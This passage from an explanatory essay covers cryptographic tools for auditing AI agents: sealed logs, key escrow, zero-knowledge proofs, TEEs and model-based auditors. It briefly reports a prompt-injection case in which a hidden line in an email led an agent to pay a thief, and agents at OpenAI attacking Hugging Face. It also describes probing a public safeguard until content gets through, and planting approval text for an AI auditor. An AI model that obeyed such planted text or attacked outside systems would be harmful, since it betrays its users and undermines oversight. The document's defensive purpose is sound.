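For each action, Bindschaedler and colleagues log the tool call the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, what actually ran, and the result. They also log the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. The readable part of the log holds only hashes and some metadata, such as the tool's name and the time, while the content is stored in separate encrypted files.

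They leave out the model's written reasoning because it differs between models, raises privacy concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. This omission would matter little for the forged invoice, since the log would include the email and its hidden line as the mail tool's result. It would have mattered a great deal in the investigation at OpenAI, where the reasoning showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

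Researchers tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented events in ten places. A hash chain alone did not reveal edits to the last entry or its deletion, because there was no later entry to expose the change. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events fixed this. Neither method could detect a company keeping two versions of its log, each consistent in itself, and showing them to different people. To make this detectable, the company has to record each tree's root somewhere it can't later change it, which is called anchoring.

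Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor roots on a public blockchain. They estimate that anchoring one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The recorder typically adds about 48 millionths of a second per event. Most of their tests used synthetic data, with only 38 events from real agents, but this delay is so short that performance is unlikely to be the obstacle. They recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral third party. The furniture maker and the timber merchant could do without one if their agents sent each other their latest roots during the negotiation, since each company would then hold evidence that could expose later edits by the other.

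A log that nobody can edit seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and avoids much of this conflict by computing its log's chain from hashes of the content and from the decisions made. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the rows, which still show each decision. The chain still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends partly on whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person.

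The recorder also lets an auditor open single entries. It derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. But anyone who obtains a batch key, for example by subpoena, can open the whole batch. The company under audit holds the master secret, so it can refuse to open anything.

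### Two keyholders out of three

Secret sharing divides a key so that no single party can use it or block its use. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a version with three shares, the key is the height of a straight line at *x* = 0, and each share is a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share is not enough.

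Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4. The line is 7 + 4*x*, and all arithmetic is modulo 13, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 13.

| Holder | *x* | 7 + 4*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Provider | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Independent body | 3 | 19 | 6 |

The provider and the independent body can recover the secret without the user. Their shares differ by 6 − 2 = 4 over one step, so the slope is 4. The secret is two steps back from the provider's share, at 2 − (2 × 4) = −6, which is 7 modulo 13. The user and the provider get a slope of 2 − 11 = −9, which is also 4 modulo 13. The secret is one step back from the user's share, at 11 − 4 = 7. The shares of the user and the independent body differ by 6 − 11 = −5, or 8 modulo 13, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 4 and a secret of 7.

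A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The user knows that the line passes through 11 at *x* = 1, but each of the 13 possible secrets gives a different line through that point. The same method works for real keys, which are numbers of about 77 digits.

For an agent's trace, each pair of holders would suit a different situation:

| Who combines shares | Typical reason | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
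| User and provider | The furniture maker wants help to find out why its agent paid the invoice | The provider pressures a customer to agree |
| User and independent body | The furniture maker believes that the provider's model was at fault, and the provider will not cooperate | The user reveals other people's messages |
| Provider and independent body | A court has approved a search of a suspected criminal's traces | The two open traces without good reason |

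Each run needs its own key, because whoever combines two shares has the whole key and can keep it. The user's device or code in a TEE would have to create the key and divide it, because the provider could keep a copy if its ordinary servers did this.

### Making access visible

Secret sharing can ensure that two holders took part in producing a key, but not that they had a good reason, because they can produce the same key for a bribe as for a court order. Researchers who study police access to encrypted data have tried to make misuse either visible or expensive.

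US courts already have a problem with secret access. Judges often seal orders for electronic surveillance and forbid the companies that receive them to tell the target. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports a complaint by federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. It also describes a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

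In their design, the judge, the police and the company each post a commitment to a public ledger at every step. The ledger shows that an order exists without showing whom it concerns. When the seal expires, the public can ask for the order, and the court can't substitute a different one. The police and the company also publish cryptographic proofs that the data they requested or handed over matches the judge's order. Judges can jointly compute statistics, such as how many of them ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing details of any individual case.

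The same ledger could record every use of the shares in an agent's trace key, but only if the holders chose to post it. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't make a log match real events. For example, two holders could meet in private, combine their shares and post nothing.

### Making access expensive

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed encryption that anyone can break at a high price. In The CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), an interview about the design, they explain that each message gets a key from a range small enough for a powerful organisation to try every key. They estimate that the electricity would cost between about $1,000 and $1 million per message, depending on the range. Before attempting any message, the organisation must also solve a much larger puzzle once, which would cost between $150 million and $2 billion. The puzzle is meant to keep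 out criminals, who would otherwise pay $1,000 for a message worth $10,000.

*A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) applies the idea to stored business records, which are more like agents' logs than messages are. In its example, a telephone company encrypts the record of each call with a key that costs $8 to break. There is no keyholder to bribe, hack or subpoena. At 100 calls a month, following one suspect for a year costs about $10,000. Following all 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion, which makes mass surveillance unaffordable.

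This would permit some of the investigations described earlier and prevent others. At $1,000 each, opening the 1,300 or so transcripts from OpenAI's agents would have cost about $1.3 million, which a government could pay after a serious attack. Opening the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search would have cost $481 billion, so the price that protects innocent users from a broad search also stops anyone from finding an unknown pattern across customers.

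Stored logs become cheaper to open as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a puzzle that costs $1,000 to solve today would cost about $31 after ten. Varia proposes choosing puzzles that will still be hard enough a decade later and making new ones progressively harder. But someone who copied a log today could wait for the price to fall, and nobody could strengthen the puzzle on that copy. Solving a puzzle also requires no legal authority, only money. Wright acknowledges that a dictator could spend whatever it took to track down critics.

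### Data encrypted before anyone was suspected

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021), co-written by Matthew Green, the cryptographer who described the business dinner, sets a stricter standard, under which even corrupt police and judges should be unable to read a message without leaving public evidence. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make the master key useless unless an audit trail exists. How feasible this is depends on when the data was encrypted.

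One system lets police read messages sent after a warrant takes effect, but only those the warrant covers. After a judge approves the warrant, the police post a notice containing the encrypted warrant on a public ledger. The sender's software fetches the latest notice and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. If the warrant doesn't cover a message, the police can't open their copy, and it reveals nothing about the content. The system can also enforce public limits, such as a cap on the total number of targets.

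The standard is much harder to meet for messages encrypted before the warrant, because the software had no warrant to refer to when it encrypted them. The only known way is extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with proof of a stated fact can open it. Here the fact would be that a judge has approved a relevant warrant and that notice of it has appeared on the ledger. Cryptographers consider a general version of this tool implausible, although versions for particular tasks may exist.

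Green and colleagues prove that any system meeting their standard for past messages would itself amount to extractable witness encryption for a closely related task, so the difficulty isn't limited to their own design. They conclude that a system with meaningful security is "impractical with known techniques". Ordinary escrow can still open old data easily, but misuse of its stored keys leaves no trace. The proof doesn't rule out the discovery of a better method.

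Agents' logs belong to the difficult class because the software encrypts each trace during the run, usually before anyone suspects anything. Only the easier method is available for now, and it would help in some cases. If a court issued a warrant against the false security consultancy in the third week of its attacks on hospitals, the police could read the traces recorded from then on. The easier method would not help the furniture maker, whose loss came from a single run.

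A sealed log that can be opened for past runs therefore has to rely on people who hold keys, or on hardware. A TEE could hold the key and release it only after checking that notice of the opening had appeared on a public ledger. Users would then have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the code, as they do with private inference. An attacker who broke the TEE could open every log whose key it held.

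### Collusion, theft, borders and delay

Adding more keyholders makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a way to unlock seized phones that requires approval from several custodians, such as courts and charities. The police must also obtain devices belonging to randomly chosen citizens, who act as a kind of jury. Monteiro's survey of such proposals, *Security Is Not Enough* (2026), notes that the scheme's inventors admit it would fail if the police secretly coerced all the custodians or routinely silenced the jurors. The scheme also requires the police to physically hold each phone they unlock. Logs in a data centre lack that protection because a thief can copy many of them at once.

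Keys that people use often are harder to guard. Defenders of phone-unlocking schemes have compared their keys with those that Apple and Google use to sign software updates. According to Monteiro, Green replied that companies use update keys far less often, perhaps once a month. Pfefferkorn noted that more people would need access to the unlocking keys, to handle requests throughout the day. The monitor in the earlier example raises 10,099 alerts a month. To open a trace for each alert, the key holders would have to combine their shares more than 300 times a day. They would soon automate the work, and an intruder could then target the automated system.

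An attacker may not need the keys if they can trick the people who hold them. The software developer Ray Ozzie proposed that the police read a code from a seized phone and obtain the matching unlock key from the manufacturer. Eran Tromer, a computer scientist, pointed out that a criminal could give the police a fake phone that displayed the code of a victim's phone. When the police typed in the key, the fake would send it to the criminal. A competitor of the furniture maker could try a similar trick on the holders of a trace key by reporting a false incident and supplying the identifier of the furniture maker's run. The holders would have to check that the trace belonged to the person who asked for it, or that a court had named it.

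Placing the holders in different countries would stop one government from ordering two of them to cooperate. Suppose the user is in Germany, the provider in the United States and the independent body in Switzerland. An American court could order the provider to give up its share, but would need Swiss or German help to get a second. This protects the user from an abusive order but also delays a justified one. If the laws of two countries conflicted, one country's court might order a holder to act while the other's forbade it.

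Delay is the most serious problem during a live attack. *Seldom* (2024), which proposes an anonymity network whose users can be identified in exceptional cases, lists swift access in an emergency among the requirements for any acceptable system. If AISI's staff had needed a judge and two keyholders before they could read the trace in July, the runs they stopped within an hour might have continued for days. An emergency key would avoid the delay, but it would be the most attractive key to steal or misuse. It is safer to let the monitor stop a run without approval and to open the sealed log afterwards, because an unnecessary pause is easier to reverse than an unnecessary disclosure.

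Monteiro finds that researchers on both sides of the debate consider none of the existing proposals ready for use on billions of phones. A sealed log for a few thousand businesses that choose it is a smaller project. The businesses can pick their own keyholders, and a failure would expose only them and the people in their records.

### Is a sealed log key escrow?

If the provider and the independent body can together open a trace over the user's objection, the arrangement is key escrow, even if each holds only part of the key. The government divided the keys to the Clipper chip between two agencies, and that was still key escrow. Publicly reporting each time a trace is opened may discourage abuse, but it doesn't change this.

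But a log can be tamper-evident without any escrow. The furniture maker could keep its own traces and all the keys, and give outsiders only the roots. It could later open one trace, by choice or by court order, and prove that nobody had edited it since the day of the run. If it had destroyed the trace, the roots would help to prove that a record once existed, which could count against it in a lawsuit. This is enough for most accidents and for attacks on the user, because the user wants the truth to come out, but not for the false consultancy, which would willingly destroy its traces and accept the consequences.

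A log can also use escrow for only some entries. Each event can have its own key, so the three holders could share the keys to tool calls, approvals and payments, while only the user kept the keys to the emails. Investigators could then learn what the provider's model did without reading Bob's messages. If the cause was in an email, they might still need the user's help to learn why the model did it.

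Whether escrow reduces privacy depends on what it replaces. A customer whose provider now keeps readable traces for 30 days would gain privacy if the provider needed a second keyholder to open them. A customer whose private inference service now deletes everything would lose privacy. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) makes a similar comparison for messaging. Without an official way in, the police turn to secret software flaws or hidden participants in a chat, and the public cannot check whether they do so lawfully. Kleppmann would prefer an open mechanism with safeguards against abuse.

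Monteiro objects that this kind of reasoning treats privacy as only a matter of security. Even a scheme that nobody ever broke would impose a structure for surveillance on everyone, including people nobody suspects. This objection has little force against a furniture maker that chooses a sealed log for its own protection, but much more against a law that requires one for every agent.

Such a law would also be hard to enforce. Blaze showed that a user of the Clipper chip could send a field that was useless to the police. A company could likewise fill its sealed log with random noise, and nobody would notice until someone opened it. Requiring that attested code write the log would make this harder, at least for agents that run on a provider's machines. The two oak merchants would never volunteer to share the keys to their agents' negotiation. Only a law could make them do so, and it would also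 have to cover every other company whose agents negotiate in private.

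## Proving facts about an agent without showing its data

The keys to a sealed log open whole entries. A company may have good reasons not to share those keys but be willing to prove one fact about what the log contains. Suppose the furniture maker buys insurance against payment fraud. The insurer wants evidence that the company's agent never pays more than $50,000 at once and pays only approved suppliers, but the furniture maker does not want the insurer to learn whom it buys from or at what price.

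Selective disclosure means showing chosen facts from a signed record while hiding the rest. The bank could sign a payment record that contains a separate commitment to each field, and the furniture maker could open the commitment to the date while keeping the amount and the payee hidden. But the insurer's question is about the amount. The furniture maker can answer it with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else.

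Gopalakrishna (2026) points out in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that a 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets names the technique. A wallet could prove that its owner is over 18 without giving a date of birth.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

Gopalakrishna works through a classic example by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, in which someone proves that they know a secret number. The prover's secret is 7, and their published value is 13, which is 2⁷ (128) modulo 23.

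1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover calculates 3 + (5 × 7) = 38 and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. This works because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵. Both are 9 modulo 23.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 11 possibilities, so real systems use numbers about 76 digits long. The example still has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover always passes (completeness). Someone who does not know the secret can prepare an opening message that works for only one of the 11 possible challenges (soundness), and with real numbers the chance of guessing that challenge is negligible. The verifier learns nothing about the secret (zero knowledge), because anyone could write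 out the same exchange without knowing it, by choosing the challenge and the reply first and then calculating an opening message to fit.

Most systems avoid the back-and-forth between prover and verifier by having the prover's software calculate the challenge as a hash of the opening message and the statement. If the hash also covers a payment reference and a fresh number from the verifier, nobody can reuse the proof for another payment.

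### A payment under the limit

Gopalakrishna built a system in which agents exchange predicate proofs, which show that a hidden value satisfies a stated rule. In the main example, a trading agent proves to a risk-checking agent that a client's order is below the client's limit. The furniture maker's insurer could use the same mathematics.

It relies on a kind of commitment that allows arithmetic. To commit to an amount *v*, the bank picks a secret random number *r* and computes *C = vG + rH*, where *G* and *H* are fixed public values. Adding or subtracting two commitments gives a commitment to the sum or difference of the amounts.

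Suppose the agent correctly pays the timber merchant $38,400:

1. The finance manager has already signed the rule. It consists of a $50,000 limit and the root of a Merkle tree of approved account numbers. The insurer has the rule but not the account numbers.
2. The bank makes the payment, commits to the amount and the account number, and signs both commitments. It gives the furniture maker the commitments and the random numbers behind them.
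3. The insurer asks about the payment and sends a fresh random number.
4. The furniture maker's software proves that the amount, 38,400, and the unused part of the limit, 11,600, both lie between 0 and 65,535. It also proves that the hidden account number is in the tree.
5. The insurer checks the bank's signature. It then computes 50,000*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to the unused part of the limit, and checks the proof against it.

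If the payment had been $60,000, the unused part would have been −10,000. The arithmetic wraps around at a number about 76 digits long, so −10,000 would become a number far outside the range, and no valid proof would exist.

The software can prove that a number lies between 0 and 65,535 by committing to each of its 16 binary digits and proving that each one is 0 or 1. A newer method called Bulletproofs proves the same thing with much less data. For numbers of 32 binary digits, Gopalakrishna measured 28 kilobytes and 749 milliseconds for the digit-by-digit proof, and 608 bytes and 6.2 milliseconds for Bulletproofs. Checking the shorter proof took one millisecond. The design also allows for lists of approved values, but Gopalakrishna did not measure the size or speed of proofs about them.

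In the forged invoice case, proving that the amount was within the limit would not have helped, because $38,400 is under the limit. But the thief's account was not on the approved list, so no valid proof that the payee was approved could have existed. A system that required such a proof before each payment would have blocked the transfer. This protection depends on who controls the list, because if the agent could add accounts, the hidden line might have led it to add the thief's. In Gopalakrishna's system, only a governance team can sign new rules, and the program that checks proofs contains no language model for an attacker to manipulate.

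An agent might also evade the limit by splitting a $90,000 bill into two payments of $45,000. The insurer could add up the bank's commitments for the week and ask for a proof about the total, without learning any single amount.

Zero-knowledge proofs are for people who should not see the data. The bank doesn't need them, because it sees the amount and the account and can apply the rule itself.

In this example the bank signs after it has paid, which avoids a problem with proofs an agent makes before it acts. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stress that such a proof shows only that a particular request satisfies the policy. The agent could then carry out a different request. Circumstances can also change between the check and the action, for example if the finance manager removes a supplier from the list.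 Their prototype takes about 350 milliseconds to make a proof and about 310 to check one, including program startup.

### A person behind the agent

A hotel that takes a booking from an agent may want to know that someone is responsible for the agent, but it rarely needs to know who. A credential is a signed statement about a person, such as a bank's confirmation that it has checked a customer's identity. An ordinary digital credential reveals everything in it each time the holder shows it. Its signature also stays the same, so businesses can match their records of the same customer, as they could with a permanent agent ID.

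The holder of an anonymous credential can prove in zero knowledge that a recognised issuer signed it and that it meets a condition, such as "over 18" or "not expired", while keeping the signature secret. Each proof is new, so businesses cannot tell by comparing proofs that they share a customer. A person using an agent would also sign a permission, such as "may book hotels up to $300 a night until 31 December". The agent would prove that the permission covers the booking and comes from the person in the credential.

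The hotel may still need the user's name if the agent does damage. The agent can encrypt the name so that two keyholders, such as a registrar and a court, must cooperate to decrypt it. It gives the hotel the encrypted name and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the hotel confirm that the name matches the one in the credential without reading it. After an incident, the hotel asks the keyholders to decrypt the name, and they decide whether the agreed conditions have been met. This is key escrow, but it reveals only a name, not a trace. The person named may also be innocent, if someone stole the credential or hijacked the agent.

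In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose BAID, a system that ties an agent to both its user and its program. The agent's identifier contains hashes of its program and its settings, and an identifier for the user. When someone starts the agent, it compares a fresh camera image with a stored template of the user's face and proves that they match closely enough, without showing either. It then proves that its settings match those registered on a blockchain. After that, it proves each step of the run, and every new proof also verifies the one before, so nobody can remove a step or change the order.

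Proving is slow. On a computer with Apple's M1 chip, each stage took 15 to 40 seconds to prove, although the program ran in less than 20 milliseconds. At 38 seconds a step, a task of 100 steps would take over an hour to prove. Checking is fast, at 14 to 93 milliseconds, but the time and the size of the proof grow with each step.

BAID also offers less anonymity than an anonymous credential. Users can register without publishing their names, but the public record lists all the agents under each user identifier, so anyone who identifies the owner of one agent can link that person to all the others.

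A face match proves that the right person started the agent, and the proofs of each step show that the registered program ran. Neither would have stopped the furniture maker's agent from paying the thief, because the finance manager would have passed the face match and the program would have run as registered.

### Proving what the model computed

In BAID, the AI model runs on someone else's server, outside the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof can in principle cover the model's computation. The provider commits to the model's parameters and the input. With each answer, it proves that this model produces this output from this input, without revealing the parameters. A customer could then catch a provider that charged for a large model but ran a cheaper one.

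Proving a model's inferences is still far too slow for agents. Gopalakrishna reports that proving one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, a run with 100 model calls would take 25 hours to prove. The figure comes from a 2024 paper, so newer systems may be faster. Allen and colleagues add that many proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with a simpler kind that is easier to prove, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one in normal use.

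VET (verifiable execution traces) is a system by Grigor and colleagues for proving that an output came from a particular agent. It covers only the messages between the agent and the AI service. An outside notary takes part in encrypting the connection, so the company hosting the agent cannot forge the conversation. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation but cannot read it. The host can later show selected parts and keep passwords and prompts hidden. AI services do not have to change anything.

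The first message in a conversation took 16 to 77% longer than usual, depending on the model. By the 32nd message, a reply took about two to eight times as long as a direct call, because the agent sends the whole growing conversation each time. VET also depends on the AI service being honest. If the service secretly switched to a cheaper model, the proof would still be valid. A dishonest host could also present an old proof as new.

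Another way to narrow the claim is to prove only that a safeguard ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) place a public safeguard program in a TEE and load the developer's private agent into it. The attestation covers the safeguard's code and a hash of the user's request and the agent's reply. The setup made responses 34% slower on average and raised the cost of the machine from 1 cent to 19 cents an hour.

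A safeguard can run as promised and still fail. Llama Guard 3, one of two safeguards that Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54% of unsafe content. Because the safeguard is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing content against it until something gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

| Design | What the evidence covers | Does it cover the model's computation? | Measured cost |
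|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate proof | A hidden value satisfies a stated rule | No | 6.2 milliseconds to prove, 1 to check |
| BAID | The user, the settings and the program around the model | No | 15 to 40 seconds to prove each stage |
| VET | Messages between the agent and the AI service | No | Replies take 1.2 to 8 times as long |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The safeguard's code, the request and the reply | Not in the tests, which used models on outside services | Responses 34% slower on average |
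| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The model's output for a given input | Yes | About 15 minutes for 13 billion parameters (2024) |

Running an open model inside a TEE would provide evidence of its computation with much less overhead. Grigor and colleagues estimate that this takes at most 1.3 times as long as running the model normally, but the evidence is only as trustworthy as the hardware.

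Even a perfect proof of inference would have shown the furniture maker only that the right model processed the invoice, including its hidden line, and produced the decision to pay.

### True statements about false records

A proof about a committed number can be valid even if the number doesn't match the company's books. If the furniture maker made its commitments without the bank, its agent could pay $60,000, commit to $38,400, and correctly prove that $38,400 is under the limit. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it more serious than the computation that proving requires. Sealed logs have the same weakness.

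The best remedy is to have someone else supply the data, as the bank does when it signs the commitments. If the bank refuses to sign, a notary like the one in VET could confirm what the bank's website displayed. Gopalakrishna proposes a third option, in which a program inside a TEE fetches the value and makes the proof. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof includes a hash of the attestation, so nobody can pair either with a substitute. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated attestation service. The program would need its own encrypted connection to the bank, or the owner of the machine could feed it false figures.

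All of these methods prove where data came from, but they don't prove that the data are true. Allen and colleagues make this point about oracles, the programs that fetch outside information for blockchains. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. The forged invoice did come from the company's email host, and proof of its origin would have made it look more trustworthy.

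As with sealed logs, a company could leave out the payments that break the rule. The bank can prevent this by signing the number of payments each month, or a commitment to the whole statement. But the insurer still wouldn't know about an account at another bank.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Every zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement to prove. In the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the policy is part of the proof system, so changing the policy means rebuilding the system. Many rules cannot be stated exactly. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, which does not reduce to arithmetic.

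Investigators often start without a precise question. At OpenAI, nobody would have thought to ask for a proof that no agent had volunteered for an experiment likely to ruin its own task.

The objection is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the statement to be proved can be written after the run, as long as it comes before the proof. If the furniture maker kept a trace of the run and gave outsiders a commitment to it that day, it could prove new facts about the trace years later. Someone would still have to think of the question, and the company would have to cooperate.

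*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) replaces the exact statement with a question in ordinary language. An AI model acts as the auditor. Its program runs in a TEE and reads the private data, and the outsider who asked the question receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The data owner first supplies a hash of every file, so it cannot change a file once the questions begin. The auditor then chooses which files to search and open, up to a limit of, for example, 50 requests per question. A hash chain records everything the auditor read, and its reasons go into a report that only the owner can decrypt.

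Rowstron tested this on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each audit covered five broad questions, such as whether the code did what the paper described, and took 20 to 85 minutes. An AI model on the outsider's side broke these questions down into 23 to 54 simpler ones for the auditor. Rowstron then repeated the audits with the wrong paper for each project. All 42 answers about whether the code and its results matched the paper were correctly "no".

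The auditor was less consistent on the other three questions, which were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Between the two rounds, 18 of these 63 answers changed although the code had not. The auditor judged one project's code complete, but a separate AI coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons.

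An outsider who relies on such an auditor has to trust a model's judgement, which carries no mathematical guarantee. The owner of the data also takes a risk. In Rowstron's tests, the TEE was simulated and the auditor sent the code it read to Google's Gemini model, so the code was hidden from the outsider but not from Google. A small open model could run entirely inside the TEE, but it would do the work less well. Rowstron expects AI companies to offer their best models in TEEs before long, which would remove much of this problem.

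The owner can also plant text in the files that tells the auditor to approve them. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this and relies on deterrence, since the signed record would contain the planted text. But an outsider who suspects cheating would need the owner's consent or a court order to read the detailed report, because the owner holds the key to it.

Agents' traces would be harder to audit safely than program code, because they may already contain text that an attacker wrote to manipulate an AI model. An auditor that read the furniture maker's trace would also read the hidden line that fooled the agent.

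Outsiders could make such an auditor more dependable by testing it on cases with known answers, as Rowstron did with the wrong papers. They could also ask several different models the same question. If the answers conflicted, a person could open the relevant part of a sealed log under the usual conditions for access.

### Twenty questions

Truthful answers can reveal too much when there are enough of them. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. Someone allowed to ask 20 questions of their choice about a database of a million customers can single out one customer, and 33 questions would be enough to single out one person among everyone alive.

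Each zero-knowledge proof reveals only one answer, but several answers together can reveal the hidden value. If the insurer could choose the limit, it could ask whether the payment was at most $25,000, then at most $37,500, then at most $43,750. It would find the exact amount in whole dollars within 16 questions.

A good defence for predicate proofs is to fix which questions can be asked. The insurer in the example can ask only about the limit that the finance manager signed. The timing of the proofs still leaks some information. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of limit checks would reveal that a company was trading.

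A model-based auditor is useful largely because people can ask it anything, so Rowstron limits the number of questions to around 40 per session instead of fixing them in advance. Each question has four possible answers and so reveals at most two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A session therefore reveals at most about 80 bits, which is too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key and far too little to copy a company's code.

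Limiting the number of questions is poor protection for personal secrets, which are often short. Eighty bits is more than twice what it takes to single out one person on Earth, and revealing whether Mike is having an affair takes only one. The content of the questions therefore has to be checked too. Rowstron suggests letting the owner of the data approve each question. If the owner is under investigation, an independent body would have to do this instead. The limit should also cover all questions about the same data, across sessions and askers, because otherwise two insurers could pool their answers, or one could come back the next day.

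These restrictions also affect honest investigators. Someone following an unexpected lead needs to ask many questions that nobody approved in advance.

### Authorisation, compliance, cause and pattern

Proofs are most useful for authorisation. If the furniture maker stores its permissions in structured form, its agent can prove that a payment was under the limit, that the payee was on the list, and that an accountable person granted the permission. It cannot prove that it obeyed the instruction to "ask about anything unusual", because someone has to decide what counts as unusual.

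Compliance rules vary in the same way. A company can prove to a regulator, without opening its records, that its agent stayed within a spending limit or ran a named safeguard. Whether staff supervised the agent properly is a matter of judgement. A model-based auditor could give a first opinion on that, but the answers in Rowstron's tests changed too often to justify a fine or an acquittal.

Proofs do little to help find the cause of a failure. They can rule out some explanations, for example by showing that the provider ran the promised model, but someone has to read the agent's data to find the hidden line. Selective disclosure becomes useful once the furniture maker has found the line. The company can then show its bank or insurer the email and the payment call, prove that both come from the trace it committed to that day, and keep the rest of the finance manager's mailbox private.

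Someone also has to identify a pattern across many companies, such as a fraud, before the companies can use proofs to check for it. Once one victim finds and publishes the thief's account number, 2,000 other companies could each prove from a signed bank statement whether they had paid that account, without revealing any other payment.
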